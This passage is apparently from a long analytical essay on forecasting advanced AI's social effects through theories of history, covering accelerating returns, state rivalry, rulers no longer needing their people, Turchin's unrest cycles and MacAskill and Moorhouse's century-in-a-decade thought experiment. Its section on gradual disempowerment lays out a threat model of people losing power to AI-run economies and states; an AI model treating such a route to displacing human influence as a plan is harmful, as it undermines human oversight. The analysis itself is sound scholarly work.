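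Kokotajlo argues directly against definitions of a slow takeoff that rely on economic output, such as Christiano's. Christiano's definition is useful for planning if, as he expects, weaker AI changes the economy before the most dangerous systems exist. That depends on how quickly firms can adopt new systems. The evidence on adoption so far favours Kokotajlo, since AI's abilities have grown much faster than its measurable effect on the economy.

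Output is still the right measure for some purposes. A finance ministry needs to know what will happen to tax revenue and wages, and growth of even 6 per cent would change its plans completely. A security agency would do better to follow what AI systems can do, how much AI research they carry out themselves and who controls them. It should treat a rise in growth as confirmation that AI has already spread widely, and should not take ordinary growth of 3 per cent as a sign that it still has time.

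## Theories of history as sources of scenarios

A theory of history can supply the events in a scenario, whereas a fitted growth curve gives a date and a rate but hardly any events. The theory identifies a force that drives change, the conditions under which the force works, and the order in which its effects appear. According to one old theory, for example, rulers grant rights when they need money from people who can refuse to pay. The force is the need for revenue, the condition is that subjects can refuse, and the order is need, bargaining, concession. To build a scenario of advanced AI from this theory, a writer asks how AI would change the force or the condition, then works through the sequence. If machines produced the revenue, rulers would need their people less, the bargaining would stop, and the concessions might lapse.

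Scenarios built from a theory of history can describe situations that have no close precedent, which a single past case can't do. But if the theory is wrong about what drives change or the order in which it happens, every scenario built on it will be wrong in the same way. Four theories lie behind many AI scenarios, and all four include checkable claims.

### Accelerating returns and S-curves

According to the first theory, progress speeds up further progress, so each advance comes sooner than the last. The American historian Henry Adams tried to measure this in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904). He roughly estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. At that rate, he wrote, every American who lived into the year 2000 would "know how to control unlimited power".

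The world's use of coal, oil and gas grew roughly sixteenfold over the twentieth century. Even if engines and power stations also became three times as efficient, power would have grown only about fiftyfold, or one doubling every 18 years. Ten more doublings would have multiplied it about a thousandfold.

In a 1909 essay, printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams proposed a much steeper rule. He divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the phase before. A Religious Phase of some 90,000 years had led to a Mechanical Phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase would end in 1917, after about 17 years, and an Ethereal Phase of about four years would bring human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted a hundred years longer, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

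Fisher and Severini (2025) write in *Making AI Inevitable* that Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. The phrase and the date come from different calculations. Adams applied the phrase to the twentieth century as a whole, after squaring the force of each phase to get the next, while 2025 was only his fallback date. His forecast is also almost impossible to refute, because it allows that people might end up controlling cosmic forces or that thought might settle into a long stationary period.

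A more basic fault of the square-root rule is that its result depends on the unit of time, which could not affect any real process. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, gave the idea its modern form. In 1983 he argued that a technological singularity, after which human affairs could not continue as we know them, was more certain than the technical steps leading to it. In 1993 he named three mechanisms: accelerating technology, machines that design better machines, and people's desire to get ahead of their rivals. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

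The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technological progress as a whole is exponential, even though each technology follows an S-curve, because a new technology takes over when an old one levels off. He traces this "law of accelerating returns" back to the Big Bang and projects it into the future. In the resulting scenario, computing gets steadily cheaper, machines match the human brain and then improve themselves, and human and machine intelligence merge in the mid-2040s.

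In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that by about 2023, 1,000 dollars would buy 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for one human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a leading consumer graphics card of the time, provided 25 to 400 times fewer calculations per dollar, depending on how precise the calculations have to be. Computing prices, the supposed driving force of AI progress, had therefore fallen much more slowly than he predicted. AI still advanced quickly, partly because companies bought enormous numbers of chips, and it has stayed much closer to Kurzweil's timetable, which has machines reaching human level in 2029.

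Kurzweil's most persistent critic is the physicist Theodore Modis, who collected the data for one of Kurzweil's central graphs. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis argues that all natural growth levels off, including growth made up of successive S-curves. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long this will take.

Early data can't settle the matter. When an S-curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential curve that matches its early stages lies above it by the fraction

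p / (1 − p).

The gap is 1 per cent when the process is at 1 per cent of its ceiling, which nobody would notice in real data. It grows to 15 per cent at 13 per cent of the ceiling, which Modis thinks most readers would call significant. He adds that a process can't seriously affect society before it reaches roughly a tenth of its ceiling. If so, any growth that is already seriously affecting society has at most about a 14-fold increase left.

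Transistor counts in microchips contradict this. Intel's Pentium Pro had 5.5 million transistors in 1995, when personal computers were already changing office work. Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023, about 17,000 times as many. Modis also expected transistor counts to increase less than eightfold after 2012, but the M3 Max had about 30 times as many transistors as Intel's Poulson chip, which had 3.1 billion that year. Growth was still slower than a doubling every two years, which would have given a 45-fold increase.

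In his best-known failed forecast, *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) declared the internet's boom years over and expected no significant growth outside the United States and Europe for a couple of decades. In 2012 he gave a separate ceiling for each region.

| Population | Online in the 2005 paper | Forecast in 2012 | Online recently |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | Ceiling of 72%, already reached | About 92% |
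| European Union (Europe in the 2005 paper) | 45% | Not much above 67% | More than 90% |
| Rest of the world | 8% | 33% after ten years | About 71% |

Fisher and Severini compare the 72 per cent with current American use of about 92 per cent. This is the right comparison because Modis's figure was for Americans only, though they don't say so. A reader who took it for a world figure would think Modis had been almost exactly right, since ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) reports that about three-quarters of the world's people are online. Creamer Media's *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains* gives 94 per cent for high-income countries. The table's figure for the rest of the world assumes that everyone in the United States and the European Union is online, so if anything it is slightly too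 low.

Modis had called his internet forecast notional, but his forecast for the American economy was also wrong. He expected growth to keep slowing from 2013. Instead, output grew by about 2.5 per cent a year over the following decade or so, faster than in the decade before.

S-curves have had successes too. Modis fitted one to American AIDS deaths up to 1988, when some people feared for the survival of the species, and it levelled off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths. The actual share peaked close to that in the mid-1990s. But it is hard to know in advance whether a slowdown marks the ceiling. The forecast also depends on which years the curve is fitted to. His curve for world population since 1900 flattens out this century, while his curve for the past 2,000 years rises to 1.75 trillion people by the year 2700.

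The graph that Kurzweil borrowed has the same weakness. Modis gathered 302 turning points, from the Big Bang to the internet, and grouped them into 28 milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, so milestones that are closer together bring greater change. An exponential curve fitted to these data put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and infinite change in about 2022. An S-curve fitted slightly better and put the next ones in 2033 and 2078. ChatGPT's release in 2022, if counted as the next milestone, fits neither curve. Modis wondered whether the acceleration was an illusion, because people remember recent events better and think them more important.

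A scenario writer therefore needs more than the shape of the past curve to decide whether AI will keep accelerating or level off. A shortage of electricity or money, for example, would be a specific reason to expect AI to level off, and the writer could estimate when that would happen.

### Rivalry between states

Vinge's third mechanism, the desire to get ahead of rivals, is also central to the theory that the political scientist Allan Dafoe set out in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Many scholars reject the idea that technology follows a fixed path, because close study of almost any invention shows people choosing between alternatives. Dafoe accepts this for small groups and short periods, but argues that military and economic competition leaves much less choice over larger areas and longer periods. A society can refuse a technology that would make it stronger, but its neighbours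 may then conquer it, outgrow it or frighten it into adopting the technology.

The theory that competition pushes rivals to adopt a technology applies when the technology gives a real advantage, rivals can see the advantage, and falling behind is dangerous. In a race scenario, one government watches another's AI improve and shortens its own safety tests to keep up. The other government notices and does the same. Before long, both armed forces depend on systems that neither would have accepted without a rival. *AI 2027* describes such a race between the United States and China.

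In its simplest form, a government builds a dangerous technology if

p × L < F,

where p is the additional chance of disaster from building it, L is the loss in a disaster, and F is the expected cost of falling behind. If p is 5 per cent and L is 100, the government goes ahead when F is 20 and holds back when F is 3. States have held back in several important cases, and F was usually small.

Japan's armies used guns on a large scale in the civil wars of the late sixteenth century. After the Tokugawa family had unified the country, Japan had no foreign rival to fear. The government restricted gunmaking to a few places, and production dwindled. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) presents this as proof that a society can turn back. Other historians reply that lords and villagers kept plenty of guns and had little use for more during two centuries of peace. Either way, the restraint ended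 when American warships arrived in 1853 and Japan again faced a foreign threat. By 1905, it had built a modern army and navy and defeated Russia.

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, during the Cold War. It already had nuclear weapons, and its officials doubted that germs would be much use in battle, so they expected to lose little. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. It gained no visible advantage from this. The case supports the idea that states give up what they don't need, but it also shows that a rival may promise to do the same and secretly break that promise.

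Nuclear weapons are a harder test for Dafoe's theory because they offer an obvious advantage. Yet of about thirty states that at least explored building them, only ten built them, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Many of the others had a protector with nuclear weapons, which reduced what they stood to lose by not having their own, and some gave up under pressure from that protector.

Competition may also select technologies less strictly than the theory implies. Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945. Jason Sharman, who questioned the military superiority of early European expeditions, also doubts that governments can easily learn which weapons work, because wars are rare and confusing. A race then depends more on who governments believe would lose than on who actually would. Fisher and Severini similarly argue that if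 human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought it was.

The writer of a race scenario should therefore say what each government thinks it would lose by waiting. The cases of restraint suggest a second version of the scenario, in which a government thinks it would lose little because it has an ally's guarantee or doubts the military value of AI.

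### Rulers who no longer need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) relies on the theory that rulers share power with people they depend on. It argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need people to run them. Workers can strike, taxpayers can resist and soldiers can refuse to shoot. If AI took over their work, this pressure would weaken, without any AI having to seize power. People's losses of influence over the economy and the state could reinforce each other. Firms with few employees would lobby for laws that suited them, and a state that depended on those firms for taxes would have reason to agree.

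*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. Many countries with great mineral wealth have poor and powerless citizens, a pattern known as the resource curse. In Drago and Laine's scenario, companies first stop hiring junior staff and then replace people higher up. Governments start to get their revenue from AI, so they have less reason to pay for the schools and hospitals that keep a workforce productive.

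The evidence that oil hinders democracy is substantial but disputed. Michael Ross compared 113 states from 1971 to 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those dependent on oil exports were less democratic than similar states. His evidence suggested that their governments taxed people lightly, which reduced demands for representation, and spent more on security forces. Kevin Tsui, in *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), studied oil discoveries, whose size depends more on geology than on politics. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, put a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after thirty years.

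Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil states might have been undemocratic for reasons that predated the oil, so they followed each country over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did harm democracy, but only from about 1980. They argued that foreign companies had kept much of the money until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. If they are right, it matters who receives the income. A government that owned its country's AI systems would resemble an oil state more closely than one that taxed private developers, though in the second case the developers might have great power over the government.

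Most of this research concerns autocracies that stayed autocratic, so it gives much less reason to expect an established democracy to fall. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and still is. A scenario in which the United States or Germany loses its democracy this way goes beyond the main historical pattern, and its writer would have to explain why that would happen.

One possible explanation is that a king with oil money still needs soldiers, clerks and doctors, some of whom may turn against him. AI might replace these workers, so judging by the oil states could lead us to underestimate the danger.

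Older history suggests that being needed isn't enough to win rights. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, which made the survivors' labour much more valuable. Serfdom declined in much of western Europe, but in much of eastern Europe landlords later bound peasants to the land more tightly. The historian Robert Brenner attributed the difference largely to how well peasants could organise against their lords. So the theory should also require that people can withhold what the ruler needs. In an AI scenario, laws on strikes and the independence of courts may matter as much as the number of jobs.

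The first stages of the proposed sequence are hardly visible so far in either the Danish earnings data or public revenue. Individual income and payroll taxes still supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, whereas Saudi Arabia's government gets about 60 per cent of its revenue from oil. Planners could watch the share of public revenue that comes from wages. If that share fell steeply while total revenue held steady, the government would be starting to depend less on its workers.

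### Turchin's cycles of unrest

Peter Turchin, a population biologist who turned to history, attributes political breakdown to competition within the elite. His theory builds on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone. When wages lag behind economic growth, employers and investors get richer, and more people acquire the money or education to expect a high position, but the number of such positions hardly changes. Some of the disappointed candidates turn against the established order and find followers among people whose living standards have stagnated. A government that is short of money can't satisfy either group.

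Turchin combines the three pressures in an index,

Ψ = M × E × S,

where M measures hardship among ordinary people, E competition within the elite, and S the financial weakness of the state and distrust of it. Because he multiplies them, doubling all three raises the index eightfold, while a low value for one can offset high values for the others.

In February 2010, Turchin predicted in the journal *Nature* that the United States and western Europe would probably become less stable over the next decade. Political violence in America had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and he expected another peak around 2020. In August 2020, Turchin and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast against counts of events from newspaper reports. They found that demonstrations and riots had increased dramatically in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries. The attack on the US Capitol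 was in January 2021, after their study.

The forecast deserves some credit, since someone who had extended the relative calm of the 2000s would have been wrong. But Turchin gave no probability and no threshold for success, and he helped to assess the forecast himself. Protest also grew in places as different as Chile and Hong Kong, so a worldwide cause such as smartphones may explain part of the increase. If his theory implied an 80 per cent chance of rising unrest and a rival explanation implied 50 per cent, his success would multiply the odds in favour of his theory by 1.6. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would now give his theory a probability of about 62 per cent. The evidence for the fifty-year rhythm is weaker, because it consists of three peaks and there was no comparable peak around 1820.

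The theory is easy to extend to AI. If AI did the work of junior lawyers, analysts and programmers, more graduates would compete for fewer good positions. Turchin has made a similar point about lawyers, whose profession is a common route into American politics, but it covers only one profession and is much less specific than his forecast for 2020. A full scenario would also need stagnating wages and a weak state. If AI made the government much richer, S would fall, and the theory would predict less unrest from the same number of frustrated graduates.

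Two other efforts that share Turchin's ambitions have not yet gone further than his, and neither forecasts what AI will do to society. The World Machines Project plans to use AI models to forecast world history at least a hundred years ahead. *What is Computational Macrohistory?*, a blog post that extends Turchin's approach, proposes to model unrest with 25 variables for each country. Its author expects the model to be reasonably accurate two to five years ahead and to predict only broad trends beyond ten to twenty years.

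A planner can still use Turchin's sequence for a stress test. Many takeoff scenarios assume a government that can pass laws and enforce them. An interior ministry could ask how its plans would work during a year of riots, with a divided parliament and falling tax revenue.

### How much of the AI debate is about history?

Fisher and Severini claim that disagreements over whether AI will transform society come mainly from philosophical views about history and technology. They call people who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". The two camps differ over whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether innovation will overcome obstacles faster than new ones appear. Fisher and Severini think science can't prove any of the answers.

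They argue that even expert surveys may contain a hidden theory of history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014) and relied instead on surveys of AI researchers. But people who already took human-level AI seriously were probably more likely to reply. The response rate was 31 per cent, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised.

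METR's measurements have weakened part of their claim since they published it in January 2025, by showing that AI can complete much longer tasks than it could then. Philosophers can still dispute whether a machine really understands anything, but an employer deciding whether to hire someone can use such figures, allowing for how tidy the test tasks are, without first settling what intelligence is.

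Fisher and Severini also listed reasons why AI progress might soon slow. AI that learns from people might only copy them, and models trained on other models' output might get worse. Progress on METR's tests has instead sped up, which is evidence against predictions of a slowdown by now but doesn't rule out a later one.

They also cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. To keep up the same rate of progress, total research effort would have to grow by about 5.5 per cent a year. METR's assessors reported a doubling of pace at Anthropic, and a similar doubling across all research would make up for 13 years of decline. Nobody has shown that the gain extends that far, but whether it does can be measured.

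Fisher and Severini's claim holds up better for AI's effects on the economy. The effects on wages and software releases have been small so far. Believers in slow diffusion see this as a repeat of the electric motor's slow spread, while believers in accelerating returns see the early part of a steep curve, and for now the figures fit both views. But the two sides can at least agree on what evidence would settle the question, as Narayanan, Kapoor and Kokotajlo did in their statement of common ground.

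### Popper's objection to laws of history

The philosopher Karl Popper rejected the search for laws of historical development. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no scientific method can predict what people will know in future, because anyone who could state a future discovery would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically. He added that human history is a single process, so nobody can test a supposed law of its development on a second history. History may show trends, but a trend can end when the conditions behind it change.

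Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Snooks has brought this charge against Kurzweil. It seems fair when Kurzweil calls the singularity humanity's destiny. Von Foerster's population curve illustrates Popper's point about trends, since it failed when the conditions behind it changed. Progress in AI also depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

However, people can sometimes predict a feature of future knowledge without having that knowledge. Chip makers expected to fit more transistors on a chip long before they knew how, and they were right for decades. Such expectations are useful for a few years at a time if planners watch for changes in the underlying conditions.

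Popper himself accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and conditional regularities of this kind are enough for most scenarios. Norway, an oil-rich democracy, is a counterexample to any law that oil prevents democracy. The narrower claim that large oil revenues help an existing autocrat stay in power has better evidence and a stated scope. Experts who rely on one big theory have a poor forecasting record, and a writer can guard against this weakness by combining several narrower claims.

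*What is Computational Macrohistory?* illustrates the form with a condition that raises the probability of an event from 5 to 35 per cent. Suppose those figures described serious unrest in a country within three years, and the condition was that many graduates could not find suitable work. A planner who thought there was a 30 per cent chance that AI would bring this about would put the probability of unrest at

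0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.14,

or 14 per cent. Historical cases can help to estimate the 5 and the 35 per cent. The 30 per cent has to come from evidence about AI and the jobs it can do.

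## The past speeded up: a century of change in a decade

Some scenario writers retell a real stretch of the past as if it had happened several times faster, rather than using a single case or a theory. In this compressed history, the events and their order come from the historical record, and only the speed is invented.

The best-known example comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and political movements of 1925 to 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. Each event moves to a tenth of its original distance from the starting date, so the Moon landing of 1969 takes place in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months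 later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty former colonies become independent states within a year, and the world comes close to nuclear war by accident or misjudgement more than once a year.

At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the government would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

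MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask readers to imagine the technology of 2125 arriving by about 2035. They call this "not just a thought experiment" because they think advanced AI will probably bring a century of technical progress in less than a decade.

### Why AI researchers might bring such a pace

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that better methods were reducing the computing power needed to run an AI system of a given ability about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run such systems grew about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI workers grow 25-fold a year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small part of the world's research. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, total effort starts to grow almost as fast as AI's contribution.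 MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to reach that point within two decades, and possibly within one.

Progress does not rise in proportion to effort, because researchers duplicate each other's work and new ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with a standard equation from growth economics, in which technology A improves at the yearly rate

g = α·S^λ·A^(−β).

Here S is research effort and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 to allow for duplication and β at 2.4 to allow for ideas getting harder to find. If research effort grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of technology settles at λ/β times that rate. If effort grows at 4 per cent a year, technology therefore grows at 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year.

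A century in a decade means ten times that rate for ten years. To reach it immediately, research effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year to sustain it, reaching 21.5 × 1.4¹⁰, or about 620 times its starting level, by the end of the decade. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold each year once it has matched human effort, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. According to the equation, that would bring more than 300 years of progress.

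The wide margin between 620 and ten million depends on the assumption that more thinking can make up for a shortage of laboratories and experiments. But many experiments can't start until the previous one has finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Phil Trammell with a less favourable version of the equation, in which growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises the growth of technology from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, about 13 times the old rate. They admit that with such a small margin "the case no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find.

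They still think a century of change in a decade is more likely than not. They argue that mathematics and computer science could advance so quickly that average progress would be high even if medicine made no progress. AI could also design much better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. These arguments about the average are reasonable, but they are less helpful to a government, which usually deals with particular products, each of which has to get through its own slowest step.

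### People and institutions keep their own pace

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that if everything sped up tenfold, including human thought, history would take the same course with different dates. They are concerned about what they call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up while people and institutions don't. They offer a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology changes as much as it did from 1925 to 2025 but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

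Rigid schedules would cause similar problems. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. The committee meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the companies announced the trial results. If technology moved ten times as fast, 15 days would bring as much technical change as five months do now.

The thought experiment's most dramatic examples come from the first version, in which everything speeds up. In the second version, Soviet ships would still take days to cross the Atlantic, and the Cuban missile crisis would last about as long as it did. Faster invention shortens a crisis only if it produces something that forces people to hurry. Missiles did this during the Cold War, since a bomber took hours to reach its target and an intercontinental missile took about half an hour. A scenario with a 31-hour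 crisis should therefore specify which technology leaves leaders so little time.

The table shows how far apart the two versions are.

| Event or process | If everything runs ten times as fast | If it keeps its usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| American presidential elections in ten years | 25 | 2 or 3 |
| Cuban missile crisis | 31 hours | 13 days |
| Notice of a Food and Drug Administration meeting | 1.5 days | 15 days |
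| Drug trial with a year of treatment | 5 weeks | 52 weeks |
| From the first satellite to the Outer Space Treaty | 11 months | 9 years |

### What compression keeps and what it breaks

A compressed history keeps the list of inventions, their order and the relative gaps between them. This is of some use, because a writer who invents a sequence may put a technology before others it depends on. But the order of past inventions is only a rough guide to the future. If AI speeds up mathematics more than medicine, some discoveries will come before others that would normally have preceded them.

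If technical change sped up tenfold, ten times as much of it would happen during anything that still ran at a human pace. A four-year presidential term would contain forty years of technical change, as if the president who took office in 1925 had also had to deal with nuclear weapons, computers and communications satellites. A forty-year career would span four centuries of change, and a power station that takes eight years to build would open after eighty years' worth.

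There would also be fewer chances to learn from mistakes. A parliament that reviews a safety law every five years has twenty chances to correct it in a century, but only two in a decade that contains a century of change. A scenario in which laws improve as they did in the twentieth century, only faster, assumes that lawmakers can make the same improvements with two reviews instead of twenty.

A scenario that compresses the past century into a decade also treats that century as typical, so it leaves out the nuclear wars that could have happened. No nuclear war followed the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although MacAskill and Moorhouse's rate implies more than ten close calls. If there were exactly ten, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of at least one such war would have been 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

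The real century was also unusually violent in some ways. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) simulates other histories using a simple model based on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. In that model, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War is about 43 per cent per century. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, and only about 11 per cent of the simulated histories had that many within 27 years.

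A writer can partly correct for this by compressing several versions of the century. One might have no world war, and another might include a false alarm that leads to a nuclear attack. Planners could then see which of their conclusions depend on events that might easily have gone differently.

### Does the risk of war follow the calendar or technical change?

Take an illustrative kind of war that starts at a rate of 0.02 a year, or once every fifty years on average. If the rate is constant, the probability of at least one such war in t years is

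1 − e^(−0.02t).

Over a century, the probability is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86 per cent. Now suppose that a century of technical change takes place in ten years. If the risk depends on calendar time, the probability for the decade is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 per cent. If the risk depends on the amount of technical change, the probability is still 86 per cent. Including the war in a compressed history in effect gives it a probability of 100 per cent.

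The risk of war could also depend partly on technical change and partly on the passage of time. If a tenth of the risk depended on technical change and the rest on time, the expected number of wars in the decade would be 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.38, nearly double the 0.2 expected in an ordinary decade, and the probability of at least one would be about 32 per cent. If half the risk depended on technical change, that probability would be about 67 per cent.

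Some plausible causes of war, such as elections, successions and old border disputes, have little to do with the pace of invention, but others depend on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a state with an effective missile defence might attack because it no longer feared retaliation, and that a leading power might start a war before a rival could overtake it, a danger known as Thucydides' Trap. They expect rapid technical change to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years. But both of their examples depend on one country gaining on another. If rivals advanced at the same speed, the risk might rise much less than the pace of invention.

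The most direct evidence on whether the risk of war depends on elapsed time or technical change would come from comparing periods in which technology changed at different speeds. A constant number of wars per year would suggest that the risk depends on elapsed time, while an increase as invention sped up would suggest that it depends on technical change. In Clauset's data, a new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars were consistent with a constant yearly rate throughout the 180 years covered. Clauset calls this stability "a profound mystery", given how much population, trade, technology and warfare itself changed.

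This is evidence that the risk of war follows calendar time rather than the pace of technological change. Suppose technology had changed three times as fast in the second half of Clauset's period as in the first, and the risk of war had risen with it. About 24 of the 95 wars should then have started in the first half and 71 in the second, which is hard to reconcile with a constant rate. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the constant-rate model passed Clauset's test with a p-value of 0.13, close to the threshold of 0.1 at which researchers commonly reject a model. Opposite trends may also have cancelled out, for example if new weapons made some wars more likely while alliances prevented others.

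The data are even weaker for large wars. Clauset counts one every 6.2 years before 1940 and one every 12.8 years from then until 2003, but the lower rate would have to continue for about another century before anyone could confidently rule out chance. Since the record is too short to distinguish even a halving of the rate from chance, it can't exclude a modest link with technology.

Analysts can also create a trend by choosing what to divide by. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs that could go to war, and 200 states form 19,900. With the same number of wars each year, the rate per pair would be about sixteen times lower among 200 states. Adjusting for population has a similar effect on measures of how deadly wars are. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no noticeable decline in raw battle deaths, but a probable decline after about 1947 once deaths are adjusted for population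 growth. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) finds possible shifts before the First World War, after the Second and in 1994, but adjusting for population often changes their number and dates. Likewise, if a planner measured wars per invention, faster invention alone could make the danger appear to fall.

A constant worldwide rate of conflict doesn't apply to every pair of rivals. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,369 gaps between successive conflicts involving the same two states, counting threats and displays of force as well as wars. A constant rate fitted poorly because there were too many short gaps and too many very long ones. The pattern implies that the risk of a new conflict is highest soon after the last one and falls as peace continues. The recent record between two particular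 countries is therefore a better starting point for estimating their risk than the world average.

Planners can't rely on waiting to learn whether the risk of war in a compressed decade follows the calendar or technical change. The probability of five years without the illustrative war would be about 90 per cent if the risk followed the calendar and 37 per cent if it followed technical change. After five such years, someone who had thought the two equally likely would put the probability that risk follows the calendar at about 71 per cent, and half the decade would be over. Smaller and more frequent events, such as military incidents or industrial accidents, would show much sooner whether harm was rising with the pace of technical change.

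### Treaties and accidents

Treaties take a lot of calendar time because diplomats have to meet, consult their governments and get parliaments to approve the result. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and states began signing the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967. If diplomacy had kept that pace while technology moved ten times as fast, 93 years' worth of technical change would have occurred between the launch and the first signature.

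Fear can speed up the last stage of negotiating a treaty. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators took about ten days to complete a treaty banning most nuclear tests, though their governments had been discussing a ban since 1958. Researchers could study how well treaties can keep up with technology by comparing how long they took in fast-changing and slow-changing fields. Until someone shows a clear difference, a scenario should allow years for a new treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligent advisers would necessarily speed up such negotiations much.

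The number of accidents depends more on how much people use a technology than on how much time passes or how fast people invent things. It also depends on how quickly people learn from earlier accidents. Suppose the use of a new machine doubles every year, and each year investigators find a fix that halves the number of accidents per hour of use. The number of accidents per year then stays constant. If use quadrupled every year while investigators still found only one such fix a year, accidents would double every year and be 32 times as frequent after five years.

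Software security provided a partial test in 2026. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) shows that discoveries of flaws that attackers could use rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, had 39 newly published flaws by early August, compared with six in all of 2025. Across all software, organisations published 45 per cent more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number of flaws that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10 per cent.

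If harm had grown as fast as discovery, both numbers would have risen by 45 per cent. The smaller rise suggests that much of the harm still depends on how many attackers there are and how quickly they work. It may also be partly because discoveries of serious flaws rose less. Attackers often first use a flaw months or years after its publication, so some of the harm from these discoveries may be still to come.

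### Mathematics and a lung drug in 2026

On at least one measure, mathematics has already advanced much faster than a century in a decade. The number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) grows roughly as n raised to some power. Between 2010 and 2024, mathematicians lowered the best known power by only 0.0024, to about 2.371, and in August 2026 METR still saw no acceleration. In October, OpenAI's AI agents lowered it to 2.25, as thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). At the 2010 to 2024 pace, that reduction would have taken about 700 years.

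The new method was one of a large batch of results. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI announced on 6 October that its AI agents had solved, within weeks, at least 372 of the about 4,000 long-standing problems it had given them. The average solution took as much computing as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. According to thezvi, the solutions covered 90 of the top 500 open problems.

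It is harder to say how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, researchers posted 743 new papers in July 2026, up from 377 in January. But METR warns that such counts don't measure discoveries, and that the value of AI's contributions is hard to quantify.

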